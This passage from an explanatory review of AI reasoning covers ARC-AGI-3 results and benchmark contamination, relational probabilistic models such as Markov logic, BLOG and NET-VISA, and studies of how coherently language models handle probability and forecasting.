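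Designers may not need to build program synthesis into the solver, though Chollet had good reason to think that short symbolic programs suit such problems. Astra arrived at something like it through training, and as far as outsiders know, OpenAI did not need a new symbolic component. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes on the games used a compact code that it made up as it went along, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to the length of a mechanism. In a separate test, where Astra could also run its own programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze game with guards, others for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

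Some of the success came from developers' knowledge of the tests. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks. Training and evaluation together took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor. The network's designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and enlarged the training set with altered copies of the examples. Since the network can do nothing except ARC puzzles, its skill is a clear case of one that came from the developers' prior knowledge.

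General-purpose models may have benefited in a similar way. *ARC Prize 2025* attributes their progress largely to "knowledge coverage", meaning how much relevant knowledge they gained in training, and warns of new forms of contamination. Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's own colour code to reason about the digits in a task, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games are secret, but its format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after that. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training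 on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used to train the model.

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience within a game by counting actions. It does not measure what a model brings to the game from training, which belongs among the priors in Chollet's formula. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it has matched people on the part that ARC Prize measures. Its score on Chollet's full 2019 definition could still be low, because it starts with far more training data than any person sees. Someone who cares only about what the finished system can do has little reason to subtract those priors, since people will use the system with them in place.

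It is also unclear how far skill at these puzzles extends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the narrower question of whether a solver that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks. In the falling-cells example, a solver might pass the test but fail when asked to make the cells fall sideways.

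### ARC Prize's current position

After the 2025 contest, ARC Prize wrote on its website that new ideas were "still needed". It was more generous in its September 2026 statement on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calling the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization. The foundation also admitted that it had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency even after AI systems could finish the games, which did not happen.

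The foundation does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that anyone had built one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. This is a fair limit on what the result shows, and it resembles McCarthy's distinction between bounded and common sense situations. But in its statement on Astra, the foundation no longer names a particular concept that language models lack, and it does not repeat Chollet's claim that they are a dead end.

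ARC Prize is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. These will be harder to score than puzzles because nobody can write down the correct output in advance. The foundation has also had less time to learn from each test, because models took about five years to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1 but less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

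## Relational probabilistic reasoning: uncertainty about objects and their relations

Someone solving an ARC puzzle can see every cell of the grid, and the puzzle's rule has no exceptions. Doctors and seismologists, however, mostly use rules that have exceptions, and they often have to infer from indirect evidence which objects exist. Relational probabilistic models handle this kind of reasoning with explicit rules and probabilities.

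### What logic and Bayesian networks lack

First-order logic is compact. Russell (2015) estimates in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that the rules of chess take one page in first-order logic, 100,000 pages in propositional logic, and 10³⁸ pages in a language that lists every state of the game. Propositional logic takes more space than first-order logic because it needs a separate statement for each piece, square and move.

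But first-order logic has no degrees of belief. One healthy smoker contradicts the rule that all smokers get cancer. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the whole set of rules becomes useless.

A Bayesian network can represent degrees of belief but not general rules. In Judea Pearl's example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm in one house. To cover a second house, someone has to add another burglary and another alarm, with the same probabilities and the same link to the earthquake. Programmers soon wrote loops to do the copying, so the general rule was in the loop. Russell notes that nobody treated this code as something a learning algorithm might produce.

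A theory of intelligence needs general rules and feasible calculations, but it must also handle uncertainty about which objects exist and whether two descriptions refer to the same one. The learner must also find most of the rules itself, since nobody can write them all down. The Singularity Institute expected AGI to need probabilistic tools "different-in-kind" from those popular in narrow AI.

### Markov logic: rules with weights

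Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, combined logic and probability by attaching a weight to each rule. A possible world is a complete list of which facts are true and which are false. In pure logic, a world that breaks a rule is impossible. In Markov logic it is only less probable:

P(world) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that world, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

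If the only person is Ann and the only rule is "smokers get cancer", with a weight of 1.5, there are four possible worlds, since Ann may or may not smoke and may or may not have cancer. The rule holds in three of them, because only a smoker without cancer breaks it.

| Ann smokes | Ann has cancer | Rule holds | Unnormalised weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |
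| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.07 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| No | No | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |

If Ann smokes, only the first two rows remain, and her probability of cancer is

e^1.5 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.82.

With a weight of zero, the probability would be 0.5. As the weight grows, the probability approaches 1, the answer pure logic gives. Unlike pure logic, the model still works when a smoker is healthy or when rules contradict one another.

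The table also contains some odd results. Ann's chance of smoking is 38%, although no rule specifies how common smoking is, and a non-smoker has a 50% chance of cancer. Richardson and Domingos therefore usually add a weighted statement for each property or relation on its own, which roughly sets how common it is.

The same rule covers any number of people, but the number of possible worlds grows very quickly, as it did with "x trusts y". For 100 people, smoking, cancer and the relation "x is a friend of y" give 100 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,200 basic facts, counting each person paired with themselves. No computer can calculate Z by summing over all 2^10,200 worlds, so Richardson and Domingos used sampling. Their program starts from one possible world and goes through the unknown facts one at a time, setting each to true or false at random according to its probability given the others. After many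 rounds, the share of samples in which a statement is true estimates its probability.

Richardson and Domingos tested the method on their own department at the University of Washington, using a database of 3,380 true facts out of 4,106,841 possible ones. Four volunteers wrote 96 rules, such as "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor". The task was to predict who advised whom. The researchers divided the department into five research areas and tested on each in turn after training on the other four, so the rules had to work for new people.

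They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Method | Score, with all other kinds of fact known |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' rules with learned weights | 0.215 |
| Volunteers' rules, logic only | 0.059 |
| Naive Bayes (probability only) | 0.054 |
| Bayesian network (probability only) | 0.015 |
| Machine-learned rules with learned weights | 0.035 |

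Logic and probability together did far better than either alone. All the scores are low, partly because the database lacked evidence for most advising relationships. The last row is more worrying for a theory of intelligence, because rules that a program found in the data did much worse than rules that people wrote. Adding the program's rules to the volunteers' rules lowered the score to 0.152. Later algorithms learned better rules but still started from relations that people had defined.

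The standard method for learning the weights was also slow. Richardson and Domingos estimated that it would take between 20 and 400 days, so they switched to an approximation that predicts each fact from the true values of all the others. This took 16 minutes.

### When the number of objects changes

A rule that applies to any number of objects may still have a weight that suits only one number. Milch and Russell (2007), in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, illustrate this with researchers and conference papers. Suppose that 20% of researchers are brilliant, and that a conference accepts 80% of the papers by brilliant researchers and 30% of the rest. If every researcher in the training data has written one paper, a model like Markov logic can fit the data perfectly with one table of weights for each pair of researcher and paper:

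| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Not brilliant | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

Now apply it to a researcher with two papers. The table counts once for each paper, so the totals are multiplied together, and the probability that the researcher is brilliant becomes

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 0.06.

Just by writing a second paper, whose fate nobody knows yet, the researcher has become much less likely to be brilliant.

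A model built like a Bayesian network avoids this error. It stores the 20% directly as a probability, and adding a second paper doesn't change it. But its arrows can't form a loop, which makes it awkward to express "if Ann likes Bob, Bob probably likes Ann". Markov logic expresses that easily, but its training data must cover the different numbers of objects it will later be applied to.

### Unknown objects

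Richardson and Domingos normally assumed that every object has exactly one name and that the list of names is complete, but they showed how to relax both assumptions when the number of objects is finite. In many problems, most of the work is identifying the objects. Russell mentions that in 2002 the search engine CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by him and Peter Norvig, because it treated variations and errors in citations as different books.

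Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced *BLOG*, short for Bayesian logic, a language for such problems. A BLOG model describes a random process that builds a world. Some steps add objects, and others set their properties and relations. In the model for citations, the process samples how many researchers there are and gives each a name, then samples how many publications there are and gives each a title and authors. It generates each citation by picking a publication and garbling its details. Given only the garbled text, the system works backwards to infer the publications. It can use citations of the same paper to help interpret one another, since they must all derive from the same title and authors. Russell reports that a model of this kind made between a third and a half as many errors as CiteSeer on four test sets.

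A smaller example comes from *BLOG*, Ferris's course slides on the language. An urn contains an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Each observation has a 20% chance of being wrong. The problem is to work out whether both draws produced the same ball.

Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two. Before anyone looks at the colours, the chance of drawing the same ball twice is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. If both draws look blue, the calculation is as follows:

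- One ball looks blue twice with probability ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34.
- Two different balls both look blue with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25.
- The chance that it was the same ball is therefore 0.75 × 0.34 / (0.75 × 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.25), or about 80%.

If one draw looks blue and the other green, the chance falls to about 66%. It stays well above zero because one of the observations may have been wrong.

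BLOG handles the same questions when the number of objects has no upper limit. Every well-formed BLOG model defines a single probability distribution, even if it allows infinitely many worlds. This partly answers McCarthy's complaint that somebody has to fix the possibilities before assigning probabilities to them. A program using a BLOG model can infer that a publication exists even if nobody listed it, but only if the model's author has already included publications as a type of object. It could not infer a type of object the author left out, such as the janitor who knows the height of the building.

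### Probabilistic programs

ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced in 2007, adds probabilities to the facts of a logic program. They used it to look for links in networks of genes and proteins. Suppose A connects directly to C with probability 0.5, A connects to B with probability 0.8, and B connects to C with probability 0.5. The route through B then exists with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding 0.5 and 0.4 would count the cases in which both routes exist twice, so the probability that A is linked to C is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. With thousands of overlapping routes, this correction becomes the main difficulty, and ProbLog handles it by converting the routes into a compact diagram in which no case is counted twice.

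Noah Goodman and colleagues at MIT presented Church in 2008. It starts from an ordinary programming language. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, and so defines a probability for everything it might do. The user then fixes part of the result and asks about the rest. In Russell's example, a program rolls three dice, and the user fixes the total at 13 and asks for the probability that the second die is even. The second die is even in 12 of the 21 ways to roll 13, so the probability is 12/21, or about 57%.

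The simplest way to answer such questions by computer is to run the program many times and discard every run that doesn't match the observations. This works for dice, where about one run in ten gives a total of 13, but a run that produces an exact set of seismic readings or the pixels of a photograph might not occur in the lifetime of the universe. Church therefore keeps one run that fits the observations and repeatedly tries changing one of its random choices, accepting or rejecting each change according to the probabilities. This can still take a very long time to reach a different explanation if every series of small changes leading to it passes through improbable runs.

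A language such as Church can describe almost any process that a computer can simulate, including one that generates other programs, so it is close to Solomonoff's theory. It also has similar limits, since Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that no algorithm can calculate the conditional probabilities for every program in such a language.

Later systems became practical by giving up some generality or requiring more work from the user. Stan, released in 2012, requires a fixed number of unknown quantities that vary continuously, which lets it use slopes to find better values, much as neural network training does. Statisticians use it widely. Pyro, which Uber released in 2017, can train a neural network to estimate the hidden causes of an observation. MIT's Gen lets users program their own search for explanations. These languages are clearly successful as tools for experts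 who already have a model in mind.

### Lifted inference: reasoning about groups

Lifted inference, which David Poole proposed in 2003, does the calculation for whole groups of interchangeable objects at once. If a model treats 100 people alike, for example, the algorithm doesn't need to consider each person separately.

Take 100 people and another of Richardson and Domingos's rules, with a weight of 1.1: if two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does. There are 10,100 facts about smoking and friendship. But the total weight of a set of smokers depends only on how many there are, which is a number k from 0 to 100. Let d = 2k(100 − k) be the number of ordered pairs in which one person smokes and the other does not. In each of these pairs, friendship breaks the rule and has weight 1, while no friendship has weight e^1.1. In every other pair the rule holds either way. So

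Z = Σ C(100, k) × (1 + e^1.1)^d × (2e^1.1)^(10,000 − d), summed over k from 0 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose the k smokers. This sum has 101 terms and replaces one with 2^10,100. No tenfold budget could make up that difference, so by the earlier test lifted inference is a real conceptual advance.

The formula also shows how badly a weight can transfer between groups of different sizes. For two people, the rule gives a 31% chance that one smokes and the other doesn't. For 100 people whose friendships are unknown, the same rule with the same weight makes it practically certain that either everyone smokes or nobody does.

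Researchers have since worked out much of where the method applies. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if each rule mentions at most two variable objects, such as x and y, computing time grows only as a power of the number of objects. In 2015 Paul Beame, Van den Broeck and others showed that some rules with three variables almost certainly have no efficient exact method. No efficient exact method is known for "friends of friends are friends," which needs three variables. For databases whose entries are independent and uncertain, Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu identified a large class of questions in which the form of each question determines whether it is easy or hard to answer.

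The calculation can also become intractable again, even with two variables, if the data record exactly who is friends with whom, because the 100 people are then no longer interchangeable. Lifted inference works best when a system knows little about individuals, which is a limitation for a useful assistant because it is likely to know a lot about them.

### Adding neural networks

All these systems need someone to supply the facts or a detailed model of how the data arise. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues presented in 2018, lets a neural network supply facts from raw data. In its best-known test, the network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, and the program contains the rule for adding them. The training data label each pair of pictures only with the sum, not with the individual digits.

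Suppose the network gives the first picture a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7, and gives the second a 100% chance of being a 2. If the correct sum is 9, the program gives that sum a probability of only 40%. DeepProbLog can calculate how this probability depends on the network's parameters, so training adjusts them to make "7" more likely for the first picture. The network thus learns to read digits from the correct sums and the rule of addition.

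The amount of computation is again a problem, because each extra uncertain picture multiplies the number of combinations. Two four-digit numbers have 10⁸ possible combinations of digits, though a program that adds column by column can avoid listing them all. Later systems use approximations to handle longer numbers.

The network can also learn the wrong meanings for its symbols. For example, a driving system might have the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" but be trained only on whether the driver stopped. The network could label pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians and still stop at the right times. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The swapped labels would cause errors under a second rule that treats the two differently, such as one for sounding the horn. So even with perfect rules, a system may need some direct evidence about what its symbols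 refer to.

### Listening for nuclear tests

NET-VISA is a good practical test of these ideas. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors and has to work out which underground events caused the signals. The number of events is unknown, and about 90% of the detections are false alarms. In 2009, Russell and his colleagues began to treat this as a problem of unknown objects.

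The NET-VISA model starts with events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude. Natural earthquakes tend to occur where they have occurred before, but a secret explosion could happen anywhere, so the model allows for events at every location. A station may or may not detect each type of wave from an event, with a probability that depends on the event's size and depth and its distance from the station. Each station also produces false alarms at its own rate. To explain a set of detections, NET-VISA proposes events, assigns detections to them, adjusts the events' positions and deletes events that explain too little.

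In data for 2009, the CTBTO's automatic bulletin missed 27.4% of the 27,294 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%. Comparisons with dense regional networks showed that NET-VISA found up to 50% more real events than the final bulletins reviewed by expert analysts. For North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, Russell gives an estimated location 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance. Few earthquakes happen there, but this hardly affected the detection. In a later run, the unusual location lowered the event's score by 12.7 points, and the total was still over 800.

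Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA as a second source of events after reviewing the older system's list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200-day periods before and after that change. The analysts' bulletin had 4.6% more events after it, or about seven more a day. This gain is much smaller than the 2009 figures might suggest, probably because analysts were already finding many of the events the older system missed. A comparison over time also can't rule out other causes, though the older system's list shrank slightly over the same period. Ali and colleagues, who work at the CTBTO, recommended making NET-VISA the main source. In June 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version that would run the full process, as they reported in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward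 the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*.

The system works because seismologists had spent a century learning how waves travel through the Earth. People wrote this knowledge into the model, and the software learned numbers such as typical errors in arrival times. The system's designers also had to write a special search method because BLOG's general one was too slow.

### What was solved, and why the field moved on

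The main success of the years around 2006 was the development of languages in which researchers can state precise models of uncertain objects and relations. For some of these models, they can now calculate exact answers quickly. Better sampling methods and compilers have also partly met the Singularity Institute's request for approximations that need less computation. One compiler made BLOG programs more than a hundred times faster.

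Learning the models remained much harder. Russell wrote in 2015 that inference and learning were still the major bottlenecks, and that little was known about feasible ways to learn new dependencies and relations. Supporters of Markov logic thought this was too pessimistic because they had published many algorithms for both inference and learning. Both views were partly right, since the algorithms worked on restricted problems, but learning an arbitrary probabilistic program includes the whole problem of program synthesis.

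The deepest gap was in inventing new concepts. Milch and Russell recall a 2006 talk in which McCarthy said that inventing new objects and relations to explain observations is a fundamental part of human learning. For example, a program that reads citations might detect that certain phrases repeatedly follow the titles and invent a type of object that people call a conference. It might also invent a relation like "colleague" to explain why the same names appear together. Programs could already group similar objects and treat each group as a new object, but the designer had decided in advance what role the groups would play, and nobody had a general method for discovering which roles were needed.

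Neural networks avoided this problem by learning their own internal features, which nobody had to be able to name. After 2012 they learned these features from raw images, sound and text, whereas relational models had needed people to prepare the data. Neural networks also suited graphics processors, because a prediction takes a predictable number of multiplications that can run in parallel. A sampler for a relational model may need a thousand steps for one question and a billion for the next. Developers could improve a network by making it larger, but improving a relational model usually required an expert to think about the subject.

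Domingos and Lowd (2019) point out that many deep networks are instances of Markov logic. If so, Markov logic could already describe the systems that overtook it, but it lacked an efficient way to find them. A lack of expressive power was therefore not the main reason for the shift.

Transformers also have a counterpart to general rules. They apply the same parameters to every pair of tokens, so something learned about one pair of names can carry over to names that never appeared together in training. Language models can also write probabilistic programs, which reduces the need for an expert. But unlike exact calculation in BLOG or Markov logic, a transformer's design doesn't guarantee that its answers to different questions fit a single probability distribution.

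## How well language models reason about uncertain relational facts

Training may lead a transformer to produce coherent probabilities, even though its design does not guarantee them. Researchers have tested language models on three abilities that relational probabilistic models were designed to have: applying general rules to new objects and longer chains of relations, updating beliefs by the right amount, and giving probabilities that agree across related questions.

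### New names and longer chains

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 11 open-weight models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities, such as who is whose parent or who is older than whom, and then asked about a relation that followed from them. In most of the 14 settings, the larger models answered reliably, and just as reliably when the entities had new names. In that sense they had learned a general rule, as Markov logic would require.

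Three entities make a very short chain, however. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests depth-recurrent transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times, on longer chains. The models had to judge whether a stated family relation followed from a series of parent and child links. The false relations were chosen so that counting links would not reveal them. For example, "grandparent" might replace "sibling", since both are two links away. Accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew. If a network gets each link right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets all the links right in 77% of five-link chains but only 36% of 20-link chains. A logic program that follows the same rules is just as accurate on longer chains, though it may need more time.

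Some conclusions also depend on facts that don't form a single chain. If Dan is the son of either Ann or Eve, and Eve has no children, then Dan is Ann's son. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) introduced NoRA, a benchmark of such problems, and found that leading neural networks for relational reasoning struggled with it.

These experiments used small or specialised networks, so they do not show how the leading models of late 2026 handle long chains. Those models can also check their steps or write a program to follow the links.

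### Updating beliefs

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested belief updating with a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

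The researchers compared language models with an exact Bayesian calculation over 624 possible sets of preferences. The calculation starts with all the sets equally likely and discards those that conflict with the user's choices. If 208 sets fit the first choice, for example, the probability of each rises from 1/624 to 1/208. The calculation then recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user.

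Most language models barely improved after the first round. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters improved most, from 45% correct to 58%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. Random guessing would give 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, nor did giving them 30 rounds.

Qiu and colleagues then trained some smaller models on an assistant that always gave the right answer, and others to imitate the Bayesian calculation, including its wrong guesses. The results below are for Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters.

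| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |
| People (on 48 of the 624 users) | 39% | 47% |

Training on the Bayesian model's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, whereas the Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far. The benefits of training on guesses also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian model would be hard to write.

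With 500 real people as users, the untrained models did well from the first round but still did not improve, because they did not learn what each person wanted. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to the models' knowledge of common preferences, such as for cheaper flights. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did learn individual preferences, and they beat the exact calculation, which did poorly when people's choices contradicted their stated preferences.

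### Inside a model trained on Bayesian guesses

A model can give the right recommendations without calculating anything like a belief. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside the same Gemma models by training linear probes to predict the exact calculation's beliefs from the models' internal activity. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and worked better on the model trained on Bayesian guesses than on the one trained on right answers.

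To find out whether the network used this information, they mixed in activity typical of a particular belief, such as that the user strongly prefers low prices. If the recommendation depends on the belief, it should change exactly when the new belief calls for a different flight. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% on this test, averaging its accuracy on cases that call for a change and its accuracy on cases that do not. The model trained on right answers scored 52%, close to chance.

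They also fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the first model's agreement with the Bayesian calculation only from 84% to 86%, so the model already used its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The other model improved from 69% to 78%, which suggests it held useful information it did not fully use. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on Bayesian guesses gives a network usable beliefs but does not make it a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

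### Newer models

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models trained to reason at length, which Qiu and colleagues did not do, and used a different task. They gave each model a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. In separate prompts, they asked for a decision under stated costs.

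This lets them separate wrong beliefs from poor choices. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 4, unnecessary treatment has a loss of 1, and the patient has a 30% chance of being ill. The expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 1.2 without it, so treatment is better. A model that reports a 10% chance should decide against treatment, and its wrong belief would raise the expected loss by 0.5. If it recommends treatment anyway, it makes the right decision but contradicts its own probability.

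With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors when they reasoned before answering. With five features, Gemini and Claude made such errors, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. Some of these errors may have been reasonable differences of interpretation, because the benchmark assumed that only the number of features present mattered and the prompt did not mention this. The models' errors shrank when Sun and colleagues instead used which features were present.

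GPT-5.5 did much worse without reasoning. Even when the prompt stated the probability, its decision followed from that probability only 87% to 90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for good decisions improved its decisions but not its stated probabilities. A developer who tests only the decisions could therefore mistake a learned shortcut for better reasoning about uncertainty.

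### Coherent answers to related questions

Suppose a model gives a news source a 70% chance of being careful. It also gives a claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if the source is careless. By the law of total probability, the claim's overall chance of being true is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

If the model answers 65% when asked directly, its answers do not fit any single probability distribution. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on such problems, asking each question in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to match another.

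OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the answers implied by their own component probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. When the prompt stated every number, all seven models did well on the simpler kinds of problem, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was still sometimes clearly inconsistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had great trouble with claims made up of several linked parts when the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words such as "usually". In these cases, Gemini's average gap was as large as the gap between 50% and 65%, and Haiku's was as large as the gap between 50% and 69%.

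Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini's persisted. The models that wrote the longest reasoning were not the most coherent. The study is small, with 95 problems shared by all the models, but its results are among the most recent.

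Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a stricter test that checks a whole set of forecasts at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In their example, a model gave a stock's return a 40% chance of falling in one range, 38.33% in the adjacent range, and 81.67% in the two combined, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bet on each narrow range and against the combined one, with equal stakes, would gain about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

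Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar to about 20 cents. The profit was higher when the questions linked two stocks or several days, where a relational model should be most useful. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Accuracy varied far less between models, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence alone is not enough, because a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

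One explanation for partial coherence is that training on text from many sources pushes language models towards Bayesian prediction, as happened with the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained. But *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real language models only partly pass the tests for a Bayesian predictor. Their predictions can change when someone reorders the examples, even if the order carries no information.

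### Language models that write probabilistic programs

A language model can also write an explicit model and leave the calculation to ordinary software. Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed this in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), where a language model translates sentences into statements in a probabilistic program. Most of the program's background knowledge had to exist already. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues had the language model write that knowledge too.

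The system reads a short story about a sports tournament and some questions about the athletes. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 first translates the results and questions into code. It then lists other relevant factors, describes how they depend on one another, and writes a program that defines them all. The system answers the questions by running the program repeatedly and discarding runs that contradict the reported results.

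In the hardest of three experiments, other people added comments to the stories, for example that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle. The system added this as a new variable and reduced the athlete's strength by 30%. A BLOG model could not have done this unless its author had thought of injuries beforehand. This partly addresses McCarthy's problem of the missing possibility, because the language model can propose the janitor and the program can then compute what follows.

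The system's answers matched people's answers about as closely as two groups of people matched each other. They matched better than Llama's answers on its own, especially in the experiment with added comments. Llama's answers tended to change too much after a surprise, such as a fast runner losing once.

However, these experiments measured agreement with people, who can be wrong. The system had trouble inventing new building blocks. For example, it could not properly handle "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers added an example of events in chronological order. Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models both to do better on their own and to write better programs, but did not test which gain would be larger.

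### Models pretrained on databases

A language model receives relations only as text, whereas a relational foundation model trains directly on databases, in which a customer's record may link to orders and each order to products. Rishabh Ranjan and colleagues at Stanford presented one called the Relational Transformer in 2025. It treats each table cell as a token, uses attention across rows, columns and the links between tables, and is trained to predict hidden cells. Because its parameters are not specific to any table, it can make predictions about a new database without further training.

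On yes-or-no questions such as whether a customer will leave, the network, with 22 million parameters, reached on average 93% of the score of models trained specifically for each task. A language model with 27 billion parameters reached 84%. This is good evidence that a network can learn relational patterns that apply to new objects and new types of object. But the database's designers had already decided which objects exist and which records refer to the same one, and deciding this is the hard part of interpreting citations or seismic signals. The network also predicts cells individually, and nothing in its design ensures that its predictions are consistent with one another.

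### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test practical judgement on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal Metaculus Cup, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

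These systems use more than a language model's first guess. Some have models from several companies investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also rerun a system on past questions, using only the information available at the time, to find out which instructions work best.

The tournament results show that incoherence on laboratory tests does not prevent excellent forecasts. They are weaker evidence that the systems reason well about probability, because the systems can also read far more than people can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, mentions that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. The forecaster considers the tournament results closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons, and writes that AI forecasters still sometimes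 misapply probability.

Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election, are closer to what relational models do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, but had no current measurement.

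### Substitute or imitation

These results could mean that networks have learned an adequate substitute for explicit probabilistic models, or that they imitate one only where they have plenty of similar training data. In *How Large Language Models Need Symbolism*, Deng and Li (2025) argue for something like the second reading. They think scaling works only where data are abundant, and that progress elsewhere will depend on well-chosen symbols. Their paper is an opinion piece without experiments, but the untrained models in the flight task behaved much as Deng and Li would predict, doing well with typical preferences and mostly failing to adapt to individuals.

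For the leading models of 2026, the evidence better supports the first reading on small, clearly stated problems. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent on problems with invented names, which they could not have answered from memory. But none of these tests of language models involved hundreds of uncertain objects that affect one another, as NET-VISA's data do.

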